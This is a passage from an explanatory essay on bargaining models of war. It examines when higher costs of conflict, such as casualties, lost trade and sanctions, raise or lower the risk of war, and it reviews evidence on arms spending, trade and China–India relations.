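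Polachek and Xiang's formula is the special case where *L* is 0 and *w* is 1. Trade that B would lose raises *L*, and trade that A would lose raises *a*. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies a more complicated model in which B may not know its own cost of war. When B does know its cost, and that cost is unrelated to who would win, the paper's solution for A's best offer implies the same chance of war as the formula here.

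The chance of war depends only on the ratio of *L* + *a* to *w*, so a measure raises the risk when it increases *w* by a larger percentage than *L* + *a*. The exception is when *L* + *a* starts well above *w*, because the chance of war is then zero and stays at zero until *w* exceeds *L* + *a*.

A cost that falls only on A always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero, because A knows its own cost and the spread doesn't change. Raising all of B's possible costs by the same percentage raises the risk or leaves it at zero, as long as A's offer stays above zero. The spread grows by that percentage, but *L* + *a* grows by less because *a* stays the same.

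### Four measures compared

The table applies the formula to four ways of making war more expensive, all starting from the $100 example.

| Measure | Smallest joint cost (*L* + *a*) | Spread of types (*w*) | A's offer to B | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $40 | $40 | 25% |
| $10 more for each side, whatever B's type | $40 | $40 | $40 | 0% |
| B's costs doubled | $20 | $80 | $20 | 37.5% |
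| Both sides' costs doubled | $40 | $80 | $30 | 25% |
| B's costs doubled, plus a flat $20 on B | $40 | $80 | $10 | 25% |

The first measure adds an average of $10 to B's cost of war and removes the risk of war, but the second adds an average of $20 and raises the risk by half.

Doubling both sides' costs doesn't change the risk of war, but it doubles the average loss from war because each war is twice as destructive.

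In the last row, the flat $20 offsets the effect of doubling B's costs. More generally, if a measure multiplies B's costs by *m*, a flat cost of (*m* − 1)*a* leaves the risk unchanged. Doubling B's costs requires a flat cost equal to A's own cost of war, and tripling them requires twice that. Imposing the $20 on A instead of B would also have kept the risk at 25 percent, but A would have offered B $30 instead of $10.

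A cost that falls mainly on resolved types reduces the risk even faster than a flat one. Suppose a measure adds $10 to the cost of the most resolved type, smaller amounts to types with higher costs, and nothing to the least resolved type. B's cost then ranges from $10 to $40. The smallest joint cost rises to $30 and the spread shrinks to $30, so A makes the safe offer. The measure removes the risk of war by adding an average of only $5 to B's cost and nothing to A's. Such a cost may be hard to find, since a state is often resolved because it has little to lose.

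*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* models outside intervention when states choose how heavily to arm as well as whether to settle. It finds that interventions that indiscriminately make war less destructive raise the probability of conflict. This fits the first measure in the table, because reversing that measure by lowering everyone's cost of war by the same amount brings the risk back.

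### Why the risk rises and then falls

Doubling B's costs raises the chance of war from 25 to 37.5 percent, but multiplying the original costs by ten would lower it to 12.5 percent. The next table shows how the same example changes as B's costs grow and A's cost stays at $20. The average loss from war is the chance of war times the two sides' combined loss if they fight.

| B's costs multiplied by | Range of B's costs | A's offer to B | Chance of war | B's average payoff | Average loss from war |
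|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0–$40 | $40 | 25% | $41.25 | $6.25 |
| 2 | $0–$80 | $20 | 37.5% | $25.63 | $13.13 |
| 3 | $0–$120 | $0 | 41.7% | $10.42 | $18.75 |
| 4 | $0–$160 | $0 | 31.3% | $7.81 | $14.06 |
| 5 | $0–$200 | $0 | 25% | $6.25 | $11.25 |
| 10 | $0–$400 | $0 | 12.5% | $3.13 | $5.63 |

Until *m* reaches 3, A cuts its offer each time *m* rises, and the chance of war follows the formula. At *m* = 3 the offer reaches zero, so A cannot demand more, as in the two-type example.

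Beyond that point, higher costs only make B more likely to accept. B refuses an offer of nothing only if its war value is above zero, meaning its cost of war is below $50. As the range of B's possible costs widens, a smaller share of it lies below $50. The chance of war is $50 divided by $40*m*, or 1.25/*m*, which falls back to its starting level of 25 percent only at *m* = 5.

At *m* = 5, the chance of a settlement is 75 percent, the same as at the start, but B now receives nothing in a settlement instead of $40. B's average payoff has fallen from $41.25 to $6.25, and most of that loss comes from settlements rather than from war.

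The wars that still occur also cost B more. At the start, only types with a cost below $10 fought, so a war cost B $5 on average. At *m* = 5, every type with a cost below $50 fights, and the average is $25. As B's costs rise, the average loss from war therefore returns to its original level later than the chance of war does. It falls back to $6.25 only when B's costs are nine times as high as at the start.

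The risk never quite disappears in this example because the most resolved type's cost of war is zero, and multiplying it leaves it at zero. If B's possible costs had initially ranged from $5 to $45, the risk would end at *m* = 10, when war would cost even the most resolved type $50 and every type would rather give up the prize.

B surrenders completely here partly because A makes the only offer. Slantchev (2014) points out in *Rationalist Theories of War* that even a state certain to lose a war can impose costs on its opponent, which gives the opponent a reason to concede something. A can withhold that concession here because B never gets to ask for it. Slantchev also notes that a model in which very costly war makes any peace preferable has trouble explaining the extreme destruction in many actual wars. He suggests that the costs of a war can grow beyond the value of the prize even when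 both sides are choosing their best strategies. A government could rely on the falling part of the curve only if the cost were very high and obvious in advance.

### When B values the prize more

Malone and Spaniel find that higher valuations can reduce the risk of war. This effect also works through the spread, because the same uncertainty about B's material costs matters less when B values the prize more.

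Suppose B values the whole prize at $200 while A still values it at $100, and A knows this. A war that costs B $40 now costs it 20 percent of the prize's value instead of 40 percent. B's cost is therefore between 0 and 20 percent of the value it places on the prize, and A's is still 20 percent. The spread now equals the smallest joint cost, so the chance of war falls from 25 percent to zero. If B's valuation rose only to $150, the chance of war would be 12.5 percent.

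A raises its offer from 40 to 50 percent of the prize, and every type accepts. A is worse off, getting $50 instead of an average of $52.50.

In the calculation above, A makes the safe offer even though it cares only about its average payoff, so the effect does not depend on A being risk-averse. The short summary *High Stakes Can Reduce War Risk*, however, describes the states that make safer offers in Malone and Spaniel's model as risk-averse.

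The effect of higher stakes in this model depends on whose valuation of the prize rises. War becomes less likely when the prize becomes more valuable only to the side whose costs are uncertain. If A instead valued the prize at $200 and B still valued it at $100, A's $20 cost of war would be only 10 percent of the prize's value to A. A would have less to fear from a refusal, and the chance of war would rise to 37.5 percent. If both valuations doubled, every cost would be half as large relative to the prize, and the chance of war would stay at 25 percent.

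Other kinds of conflict can give the opposite result. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a confrontation in which neither side makes an offer. Each side privately estimates what it would gain by prevailing and decides how far to escalate before it concedes. If a disaster happens before either concedes, at a point neither can predict, both get nothing.

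In that setting, higher stakes make both sides hold out longer. On a scale where conceding safely is worth 1, one of the model's examples raises the average gain from prevailing from 0.5 to 0.67, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 87 to 81 percent. Both sides are worse off on average despite the larger gain.

In Sorokin and Winter's model, however, a wider spread makes peace more likely. They compare sides that know only the average value of prevailing with sides that each know its exact value to them. Better knowledge moves the two sides' estimates further apart without changing their average. It raises the chance of peace from 80 to 87 percent when the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and from 29 to 53 percent when it can be as high as 10. The confrontation ends as soon as one side gives way, so peace is more likely if one of them discovers that it has little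 to gain. In the bargaining model, a wide spread is dangerous because A can exploit it by making a harder demand.

### Casualties, lost trade and sanctions

The costs of war that Slantchev lists include lives and property, the expense of supplying an army, and the damage to an economy that loses workers and resources to the fighting. None of these is inherently flat or proportional. A cost is close to flat if A can estimate how much it would hurt B and it would hurt a resolved B as much as an unresolved one.

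Casualties will often fail this test. A may know roughly how many soldiers B would lose but not how much B's leaders would mind. A leader who would lose office after 10,000 deaths has a high cost of war, while one who can suppress the news has a low cost. Weapons that doubled B's casualties would add much more to the first leader's cost than to the second's, as when B's costs double in the table. If the weapons doubled casualties on both sides, this would be closer to doubling both sides' costs, which leaves the risk unchanged.

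This matters for the idea that armed states keep the peace by making war terrible. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) reports that higher military spending substantially increases battlefield casualties. Under the formula, the effect of these casualties on the risk of war would depend on which side suffered them and how differently B's possible leaders would react to them.

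Even B's leaders may not know the political cost of casualties. Gibilisco and colleagues mention that American administrations privately tried to gauge the domestic costs of war before the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In their model, B can pay to find out its own cost before A makes its offer, and A can't see whether B has done so. If B never finds out, A offers what war is worth to B on average and B accepts, so there is no war.

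Learning whether it is resolved is worth at most one-eighth of the spread to B. In the $100 example, that is $5, or $10 if B's war costs double. If an honest assessment cost $6, B would not make one at its original war costs, and there would be no war. If those costs doubled, B would sometimes make the assessment, discover that it was resolved and refuse A's offer. A proportional increase in war costs can therefore lead B to acquire the private information that makes such an increase dangerous.

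Gibilisco and colleagues also find cases where more uncertainty leads to less war. A makes a low offer meant for a B that knows its cost, and a B that doesn't know its cost refuses it by mistake. Greater uncertainty gives B more reason to learn its cost, and B may then find that it should accept. But these cases require *L* + *a* to be negative, so the most resolved type of B must gain more from the fighting itself than A would lose. They therefore don't arise when war is costly to every type.

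Lost trade is closer to a flat cost than casualties are, because governments publish trade figures that both sides can read. But the figures do not show how easily B could find other buyers, or whether its leaders depend on the firms that would suffer. The result depends heavily on how these hidden differences relate to B's resolve.

Suppose the chance of war is again 25 percent before trade is considered, and war would destroy trade worth $10 to A and an average of $10 to B. If every type of B loses exactly $10, the chance of war falls to zero. If B's loss instead runs from nothing for the most resolved type to $20 for the least resolved, B's total cost is between $0 and $60. The chance of war stays at 25 percent because the smallest joint cost and the spread have both grown by half. If B's loss is anywhere between $0 and $20 but is unrelated to its resolve, the chance of war falls to about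 14 percent. This last figure comes from solving for A's best offer directly, because B's total cost is no longer evenly distributed. The average amount of trade at stake is the same in all three cases, so measuring only the volume of trade would not distinguish them.

Sanctions that would follow an attack vary in the same way. Freezing a known sum that B holds abroad takes a similar amount from every type. An embargo is more likely to widen the differences in losses between types, because its effect depends on stockpiles, smuggling routes and the patience of B's public, all of which B knows better than A does. A government that has quietly prepared for an embargo loses little from it and may be resolved for that reason, while an unprepared one could lose a great deal. This larger potential loss gives A more to gain by guessing that B is unprepared.

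Even a frozen bank account is a flat cost only if A knows how much B values the prize. If A doesn't know this, the same loss matters more to a B that values the prize less, as is also true of lost trade.

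## Whether the result survives other ways of bargaining

In the examples so far, A makes one final offer and B either accepts it or goes to war. In actual crises, both sides can make proposals, a mediator may step in, and a refusal need not lead straight to fighting. If higher costs could make war more likely only because A makes a single offer, the result would matter much less.

### What holds under any procedure

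Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, study all bargaining procedures at once, using a theorem from economics called the revelation principle. Under any procedure, each type of B ends up with some chance of war and some settlement if there is no war. Any type could behave as another type would, so no type can prefer another's outcome to its own. No procedure, however complicated, can produce a set of outcomes that violates this condition.

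A war costs an unresolved B more than a resolved one, by *H* − *L*, so a resolved B has less reason to avoid behavior that makes war more likely. Under every procedure, a resolved B therefore fights at least as often as an unresolved one. It must also get at least as good a settlement when it doesn't fight, since otherwise it would copy the unresolved type and get better terms at less risk. The political scientist Jeffrey Banks (1990) proved results of this kind for disputes in which only one side has private information.

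Fey and Ramsay show that the chance of war also never rises with a state's own cost when both sides have private costs. This result compares different types of B in the same crisis, where A has the same beliefs about all of them, so it doesn't prove that higher costs keep the peace. When B's costs triple and A knows it, A faces a different set of types and makes a different offer. Resolved types still fight more often than unresolved ones in the new crisis, but war can be more likely than it was in the old one.

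Their analysis also links each type's payoff to its chance of fighting. An extra dollar of war costs hurts B only if it fights, so B's payoff falls by a dollar times its chance of war. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything between *L* and *H*, adding up these losses across the types gives

chance of war = (payoff of the most resolved type − payoff of the least resolved type)/*w*.

In the $100 example, the most resolved type fights and gets $50, the least resolved accepts $40, and the spread is $40, so the chance of war is 10/40, or 25 percent. After B's costs double, the payoffs are $50 and $20 and the spread is $80, so the chance is 30/80, or 37.5 percent. These match the earlier answers, but this formula doesn't depend on who makes the offer. Under any bargaining procedure, higher costs raise the risk of war if they widen the gap between the types' payoffs by a larger percentage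 than they widen the spread.

### A split that matches the odds of victory

If every type of B gets the same payoff, the formula puts the chance of war at zero, and Fey and Ramsay describe a simple way to achieve this. An arbitrator proposes a split that matches each side's chance of winning, and each side can accept it or fight. In the $100 example, the arbitrator proposes $50 each. Each side expects war to yield $50 minus its own cost of fighting, so both accept, and neither needs to know the other's cost.

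This is a serious objection to the view that higher costs can provoke war. Every type prefers the $50 split to war, whether B's costs stay the same, triple or grow tenfold. Uncertainty about costs therefore never makes war unavoidable, and under this procedure raising costs can't create a risk of war.

Higher costs make a peaceful split easier to find. In the two-type example where A's cost is $15 and B's is $5 or $15, any fixed split that gives B between $45 and $65 is better than war for A and for both types of B. When B's costs triple, the range widens to between $35 and $65. Its width is always *L* + *a*, the smallest joint cost of war. War still becomes more likely because A has more to gain from an offer outside the range.

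A bargaining procedure that always avoids war must give B the same expected settlement whatever its resolve, because otherwise an unresolved B would act like a resolved one. Fey and Ramsay conclude that B can benefit from being resolved only where there is some risk of war. They also show that if both sides' costs of war are private and could be as low as zero, a procedure that always avoids war must give each side an expected settlement equal to its chance of winning.

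The arbitrator also needs to know each state's chance of winning. Suppose the costs are known, but each state has private information about its own strength, and the strongest type of each expects to win 70 percent of the time. Their expected shares add up to 140 percent of the prize. Fey and Ramsay prove that if the joint cost of war is less than the extra 40 percent, every procedure carries some risk of war. Above that level, their theorem no longer rules out a procedure that always keeps the peace. Higher costs can therefore be more useful for keeping the peace when the uncertainty is about strength than when it is about resolve.

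### When B makes the offer

Peace doesn't require an arbitrator if the informed side makes the offer. In the $100 example, B knows that A's war value is $30, so B offers A $30 and keeps $70, and A accepts. Every type of B makes the same offer, because what B would lose in a war doesn't affect what A will accept. Doubling B's costs therefore doesn't change the offer, and raising A's cost only lets B keep more.

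Higher costs therefore make war more likely only if the uninformed side has some power to make demands, though it doesn't need all of it. Suppose a coin toss decides which side makes the final offer. There is no war when B makes it, so the chance of war is half what it is when A always makes the offer. It still rises by half when B's costs double, from 12.5 percent to 18.75 percent.

### Why A might refuse a fair split

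An arbitrator can keep the peace only if A agrees to let one decide. In the two-type example, the arbitrator would give A $50. A expects $55 from making its own offer when B's costs are at their original level, so accepting arbitration would mean giving up $5. After B's costs triple, A expects $71 and would give up $21. The increase in B's costs therefore makes A less willing to accept arbitration, which would remove the risk of war that the increase creates.

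No other fixed split would satisfy everyone either. A would want at least $71, which would leave B with at most $29, less than the $35 that war is worth to a resolved B.

The two sides might do better by reaching an agreement before B knows its type. B gets $17 on average if A makes the hard offer and $35 if A makes the safe one. A gains only $6 by making the hard offer, so B could pay A between $6 and $18 to promise the safe one. The model of trade by Martin and colleagues lets states choose their procedure at this early stage, which helps explain why it is so favourable to peace. But B will often know its resolve before a crisis begins. And once B has paid, A gains $6 by breaking its promise, and no court can enforce it.

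Fey and Ramsay have therefore shown that peace is possible at any level of costs, but not that states will choose it. A government that can make demands from a strong position usually has a reason to do so. Fey and Ramsay's result is more encouraging when both sides have already agreed to settle a dispute by a fixed rule, especially if they agreed before either knew which side the rule would favor.

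### Signals that cost something

Another way to avoid war is for B to show that it is resolved. Gartzke and colleagues think this is the main reason that economic ties reduce conflict. In their model, B can cut its ties with A before A makes a demand. If B is ready to fight, it expects to lose those ties anyway, so it is more willing to cut them. When A sees B cut them, it makes a better offer.

A signal of this kind can easily fail. In the example where B's cost is either $10 or $30, suppose trade is worth $10 to each side. If B keeps the trade and A concludes that B is unresolved, A offers $10, which is worth $20 to B with the trade included. If B cuts the trade and A concludes that B is resolved, A offers $40. An unresolved B would then cut the trade too, to get $40 instead of $20. Losing $10 of trade doesn't deter it, because A would have taken that $10 anyway by demanding more. The signal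 could distinguish the two types if an unresolved B valued the trade much more than a resolved one did and A could not take that value back. The example shows that costly ties do not guarantee a credible signal, but it doesn't refute Gartzke and colleagues' formal model, which rests on different assumptions.

Gartzke and colleagues see the financial measures in their two historical cases as signals of resolve, but the measures also did direct damage, and the target states may have given way to stop it. In 1911 France sent troops to Fez in Morocco, and Germany demanded compensation. After talks broke down in July, French and British withdrawals from German banks led to a financial crisis that threatened Germany's ability to keep its currency convertible into gold. Germany gave way in November. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States sold pounds and threatened to block Britain's access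 to the International Monetary Fund, and Britain ordered a ceasefire. Britain seems especially likely to have given way to stop the damage, because it had little reason to fear an American attack.

Polachek and Xiang conclude from their model that signalling isn't needed to explain why trading countries fight less. The signalling explanation overlaps with theirs, because cutting a trade tie can show resolve only if losing the tie is costly.

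### Threats that cost nothing

Fearon's proof that talk cannot change A's demand assumes that A can change little else. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, also lets the threatened state look for allies, build up its forces or strike first. A threat is then risky even though it is only talk, because the other side may believe it and prepare for war. An unresolved state has less reason to accept that risk, so a threat can be evidence of resolve.

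Trager's main example is from the autumn of 1876, when Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not promise to stay neutral. It had staked nothing in public and spent nothing, but Russia then expected Germany to support Austria. A Russian diplomat whom Trager cites said this was why Russia gave up the idea of declaring war on Austria. The warning was believable partly because giving it put Germany's good relations with Russia at risk.

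The same mechanism can keep a resolved state quiet. If the state expects a warning to make its opponent arm or attack first, it may prefer to catch the opponent unprepared. War can then happen even though a warning would have prevented it. In Trager's simulations, this form of diplomacy still makes conflict less likely overall.

Higher costs of war could make such threats harder to believe. When B's costs tripled in the two-type example, an unresolved B's gain from passing as resolved rose from $10 to $30, so only a greater risk of provoking A would deter it from bluffing. But a war that followed a failed bluff would now cost it $45 instead of $15. Talk could become more or less informative, depending on how likely A is to respond to a threat by preparing for war or starting one.

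### When A can make another offer

The result applies to the short run, when a crisis occurs before A has learned B's type. If A learns it, A can offer B exactly its war value, and higher costs affect only the terms of the settlement. How widely the result applies therefore depends largely on whether A can learn B's type by bargaining, without a war.

After B's costs triple, only a resolved B would refuse a final offer of $5. If A could make a second offer, an unresolved B could refuse the $5 too, hoping for more. Suppose A would take a refusal as a sign that B was resolved and raise its offer to $35. If waiting cost an unresolved B $2, it would accept nothing below $33 at the start, so A would gain almost nothing by starting low.

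*Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs 2024) describes this as a proposer competing with its own future offers. In the extreme case, which economists call the Coase conjecture, the side making the offers gives up the whole benefit of settling at once. A's hard demand is dangerous partly because it is final. A leader known to improve rejected offers has less reason to make a hard demand.

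But a resolved B also has to be willing to wait. A's second offer of $35 would be exactly what war is worth to B, so if waiting made B any worse off, B would do better to fight immediately. A could promise to offer more than $35 later, but once B had waited, A would have no reason to keep the promise. So repeated offers are a more reliable protection when refusing leads to a pause or a limited clash than when B can go straight to a decisive war.

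In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, as Fey and Ramsay describe it, either state can go to war in any round, even one in which it has just made a proposal. The model has a peaceful outcome in which A does not need to learn B's type. Either both types of B accept A's first offer, or both refuse it and make the same counteroffer, which A accepts. The two types get the same payoff, as they must if there is no risk of war.

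Learning creates another problem if A and B expect to bargain again. If B accepts a low offer, it shows that it is unresolved, and A can use this against it next time. With B's costs tripled, A would offer $5 in the next dispute to a B it knew to be unresolved, but $35 to one it believed to be resolved. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Debs studies it in a model where A and B bargain over a new prize in each of two periods, and A cannot commit in the first to what it will offer in the second. B asks for more in the first period to make up for the worse terms it expects later. Debs concludes that A's inability to promise generous offers later is not in itself a convincing cause of war.

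### When A learns only a little

Full knowledge of B's type removes the risk of war in these models, but partial knowledge can increase it. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows this for uncertainty about who would win. The side making the offer initially thinks that its chance of victory is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It then gets a piece of news, such as the result of a skirmish, which is more likely to be good if its true chance of victory is high.

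Suppose the two sides' costs of war add up to 20 percent of the prize. The chance of war is then 80 percent without any news, 84 percent after bad news, and about 67 percent after good news. Both kinds of news make the proposer less uncertain, but they also change what it expects from war and therefore what it demands. After bad news it offers more, but not enough to offset the greater likelihood that its opponent is strong.

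Good and bad news are equally likely here, so one skirmish lowers the average chance of war to about 76 percent, even though it makes war more likely half the time. Fey also finds cases where, after many pieces of news, the risk of war is almost certain to be higher than it would have been with none. But with enough news, the proposer learns its true chance of victory and the risk disappears.

A similar problem can arise when A learns about B's resolve, and higher costs can make it worse. In the two-type example, suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is resolved. A makes the safe offer both before and after B's costs triple. Suppose A then receives an intelligence report on B's type that is right 70 percent of the time. If the report indicates that B is unresolved, A lowers its estimate of the chance that B is resolved to 39 percent. With B's original costs, A makes the hard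 offer only if that estimate is below one-third, so it still makes the safe offer. After the costs triple, the threshold is one-half, so A makes the hard offer.

A has a 46 percent chance of getting such a report, so once B's costs have tripled, the possibility of one raises the overall chance of war from zero to 18 percent. A perfectly accurate report would have kept the peace. Better intelligence can therefore make war more likely when a small change in A's beliefs can change its offer.

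### When B has to learn its own resolve

B may also be uncertain about its own cost of war, as in the model by Gibilisco and colleagues. They compare what A would offer to a B that has spent resources to learn its cost with what it would offer to one that hasn't. A offers more to the informed B if the spread of types is less than twice the average total cost of war, because a better offer is then a fairly reliable way to avoid a costly war. If the spread is larger than that, A offers the informed B less.

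In the $100 example, the spread and the average total cost are both $40, so A offers $40 to an informed B and $30 to an uninformed one. As long as war is costly for every type, the spread cannot exceed twice the average total cost, so A always offers an informed B at least as much as an uninformed one.

Making it more expensive for B to learn its own cost of war can raise the risk of war, up to a point. In the same example, if learning costs B less than $1.25, B always learns and the chance of war is 25 percent. As the price rises towards $5, B learns less often, but A also lowers its offer from $40 towards $30, so B is more likely to refuse if it has learned that it is resolved. This second effect is stronger, so the chance of war rises to about one-third. Above $5, B doesn't learn, and there is no war.

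In Sorokin and Winter's model of escalation, higher stakes make disaster more likely. Raising the chance that each step of escalation ends in disaster does not, because both sides then give way earlier, by exactly enough to leave the chance of peace unchanged. In the bargaining model, by contrast, A raises its demand when war becomes more costly for B.

In that model, peace becomes more likely when both sides understand their own stakes better. If the two sides start out equally well informed, a small improvement for only one of them also makes peace more likely, by about half as much as the same improvement for both. But if one side already understands its own stakes better than the other understands its own, a small improvement for only one of them can make disaster more likely.

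## What the record of trade, arms spending and disputes shows

Governments often justify military spending as a way to make war too costly for an opponent to start. Benmelech and Monteiro test this idea in *Military Spending and War* with 75 years of data on 161 countries. They find that higher spending has no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run. In the long run, the risk falls slightly and stays lower, but the wars that still happen kill more people.

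### Military spending

The data cover 299 conflicts, each with at least 25 battle deaths a year and a government on at least one side. Most are civil wars. On average, a country was in conflict in 26 percent of years, but in conflict with another state in only 3 percent.

Benmelech and Monteiro compare each country with itself in other years rather than with other countries, because a country with hostile neighbours probably spends more on arms and fights more. They also remove the effects of worldwide changes, such as the end of the Cold War, and allow for whether the country was in a conflict the year before.

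In the unadjusted data, a 12 percent rise in arms spending, the average yearly change, goes with a 1.9 percent higher risk of conflict in the same year. Comparing each country with itself over time and removing worldwide changes reduces this to 0.18 percent, too little to distinguish from zero. About 15 years later, the risk is 2.4 percent lower. These are percentages of the average risk, so the long-run fall is from 26 percent to about 25.4 percent. A country that raised its spending by 12 percent every year for ten years would roughly triple its budget, and its estimated risk of conflict would fall by 8.3 percent.

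Governments also arm because they expect a war, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore treat their estimates as an upper limit and think the true effect may be more peaceful. But other hidden influences could make spending look safer than it is. A government that gets better at collecting taxes, for example, might spend more on its army and also face fewer rebellions. They calculate that such influences would have to be at least 1.5 times as important as the factors they control for to explain away the long-run fall, but they still warn against reading the long-run estimates as causal.

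The estimated effect on casualties is much clearer. When total arms spending by all sides in a conflict rises 12 percent, battle deaths rise by 1.8 percent a year. A country that spends 12 percent more loses 3.4 percent fewer of its own people in battle, so a larger share of the dead are on the other side. In the bargaining model, arming therefore raises an opponent's cost of war, which may tempt the country that arms to demand more.

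A 12 percent rise in arms spending goes with a 3.6 percent lower long-run risk of conflict in democracies and a 0.84 percent higher risk in autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro suggest that democracies more often arm for defence because they are less likely to start wars of aggression. If so, the result fits the view that higher costs of war are dangerous when A exploits them to make a harder demand. But democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways. The results also differ between countries with low and high corruption, so the explanation could be better government in general.

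The evidence is weaker for wars between states, which the bargaining model is about. In the country data, the long-run fall comes entirely from civil conflicts, and only in countries with deep ethnic divisions. Benmelech and Monteiro also study pairs of countries that have been in conflict at least once. A pair's joint spending has no significant effect on whether the two countries fight directly. If the count includes indirect conflicts, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, an 11 percent rise in joint spending is associated with a risk of conflict about 5 percent lower ten years later. That result rests on at most 61 conflicts.

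Benmelech and Monteiro conclude that making war much deadlier makes it only slightly rarer. They think this may be because conflicts tend to continue from one year to the next. Another possible reason, based on the bargaining model, is that arming may raise both sides' costs of war by the same percentage and so leave the risk unchanged. We can't tell from the casualty figures which explanation is right, because they don't measure how much each side's leaders minded the deaths or how much their opponents had expected them to mind.

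Military technology could also link the cost of war to its frequency. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. If attacking is much easier than defending, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. If attackers have only a moderate advantage, states need large armies to deter each other, and wars are longer and more destructive when they happen. So even if less destructive wars turned out to be more common, high costs might not be what kept states from fighting, because easy attack could have made wars both more likely and less destructive.

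Arming is also an expensive way to prevent war. Coe and Dalton (2023) estimate that arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war did between 1960 and 2008. A military build-up that reduces the risk of war by a few percent could easily cost more than it saves.

### Trade

Over the past two centuries, trade and war have had no simple relationship. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, points out that trade grew quickly in the late nineteenth century while military conflicts remained common. Trade and conflict both declined between the world wars. After 1945 trade grew again and conflicts became less frequent.

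The first large statistical study, by Solomon Polachek in 1980, covered 841 pairs of countries over ten years and found less conflict between countries that depended on each other for trade. According to Thoenig, many later studies agreed, but a few found no effect, and Katherine Barbieri found in 1996 and 2002 that trade made conflict more likely.

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure dependence. Barbieri used a partner's share of a country's total trade, while John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who argued that trade promotes peace, measured trade with the partner relative to the size of the country's economy. A country that trades very little might do most of that trade with one neighbour. It would then count as highly dependent under Barbieri's measure, even though losing the trade would cost it little.

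Neighbours also trade more with each other than distant countries do, and they have more to fight over, such as the position of a border. Comparing different pairs of countries can therefore make trade look dangerous when the real cause is proximity. War also reduces trade, which can make trade seem better at preventing war than it is. Most early studies, whichever side they supported, did not deal with these problems properly. More recent ones usually compare the same pair of countries in different years.

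Martin and colleagues studied pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. They measured the share of each country's spending that went on imports from the other and the share that went on imports from elsewhere. Military disputes were less likely when the two countries imported more from each other and more likely when they imported more from elsewhere. Both effects were sizeable for countries close together.

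These results match the predictions of their bargaining model, and other studies have found similar patterns. In 2016, for example, Hadjiyiannis and colleagues found that trade agreements reduced conflict between members but increased it between members and outsiders.

A simulation by Thoenig shows how strong the second effect could be. If two nearby countries stopped all foreign trade, their chance of settling a dispute peacefully would rise by about 43 percentage points on average, because neither could rely on other countries to replace what a war destroyed. But their peacetime consumption would fall by about 16 percent. For France and Germany, which trade a great deal with each other, the same change would make peace slightly less likely. Thoenig presents the exercise as an illustration of the model, not as advice.

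Most of these studies count smaller uses of force and displays of force as well as wars, because there have been fewer than 150 wars between states since 1815. Researchers also usually observe only whether a military dispute occurred. That depends on whether the countries had a disagreement and whether it then escalated, but the bargaining model is only about escalation.

Vincent Vicard estimated the effects of the two kinds of trade separately in a 2012 study of the years 1950 to 1991. Trade with third countries made a dispute more likely to turn into a war, but trade between the two disputing countries had no significant effect. This supports the opportunity cost argument less strongly than the results from Martin and colleagues do. However, Vicard did not correct for the effect of conflict on trade.

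Lost trade can be a large part of a war's cost, despite the doubts of Gartzke and colleagues. Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor estimated that trade between enemies fell by 85 percent in the wars they studied, which included both world wars. They put the cost of the Second World War at 6.6 percent of national income for the average country that fought in it, and the loss from reduced trade at 2.5 percent.

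But these are averages, and a war can affect people in the same country very differently. Russia bought 25.7 percent of Ukraine's exports in 2012 but only 9.9 percent in 2016, after fighting began between the two countries in 2014. Vasily Korovkin and Alexey Makarin found that trade fell more for firms in districts with fewer ethnic Russians. Total exports before the war would not have shown this difference. To judge a government's resolve, a rival would also need to know which firms were likely to suffer and how much the government cared about them.

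Vicard's study of trade agreements comes closer to testing the effect of private information. Customs unions and common markets reduced the chance that a dispute between members would become a war by about two-thirds, after he allowed for how much the members traded. Looser agreements, such as free trade areas, had no similar effect. Thoenig suggests that closer unions help because leaders and officials meet regularly and learn more about each other. In the bargaining model, that would reduce the spread of types without changing the average cost of war. But regular meetings can also build trust, and Vicard did not measure what the leaders knew.

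### China and India

Spaniel and Malone use relations between China and India from 1949 to 2007 to illustrate their argument that higher costs can lead to war. A detailed history of one pair of countries may show whether leaders misjudged each other's resolve, which large datasets leave out, but it can't show how often higher costs lead to war.

Trade can explain little of this period. *One mountain, two tigers*, a master's thesis on relations between China and India, describes economic ties as negligible until about 2003. The two countries fought their only full war in 1962, when they had almost no trade to lose. That war has several other possible explanations. India had set up military outposts in areas that both countries claimed, China's repression of Tibet had damaged relations, and Mao was in political trouble at home after his farm policies failed.

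The long calm that followed does not fit the opportunity cost argument well either, because it began decades before trade became important. In 2019, the Stimson Center's *Clarify and Respect the Line of Actual Control* noted that there had been no shooting along the disputed border since 1967. There were still a major military confrontation in 1987 and long standoffs in 2013 and 2014.

The years after 2007 are a better test because there was much more trade at stake. In June 2017 China started building a road at Doklam, which Bhutan also claims, and India sent troops at Bhutan's request to stop the construction. Hsueh (2017), in *The Limited Liberal Commercial Peace Effect in the 2017 Sino-Indian Border Conflict*, treats the standoff as evidence that trade has only a limited effect in keeping the peace. In October 2019 Xi Jinping and Narendra Modi held a summit that was almost entirely about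 trade. According to *Unsettled Borders*, they said repeatedly that their shared economic goals would come before the border dispute. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers killed each other in hand-to-hand fighting in the Galwan valley.

The rise in both trade and confrontations is consistent with each government expecting the other to back down to protect its economy. But both countries had also been building roads and bases near the border, which made their patrols more likely to meet. Both had become richer and better armed, and India resented its trade deficit with China. Their nuclear weapons may have made a large war less likely while leaving room for small clashes.

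Spaniel and Malone's mechanism would have stronger support if records showed that a government saw its rival had more to lose, demanded more for that reason, and then misjudged how much the rival would accept. Without such records, the border clashes are compatible with the mechanism but do little to support it over the alternatives.

### Lawsuits

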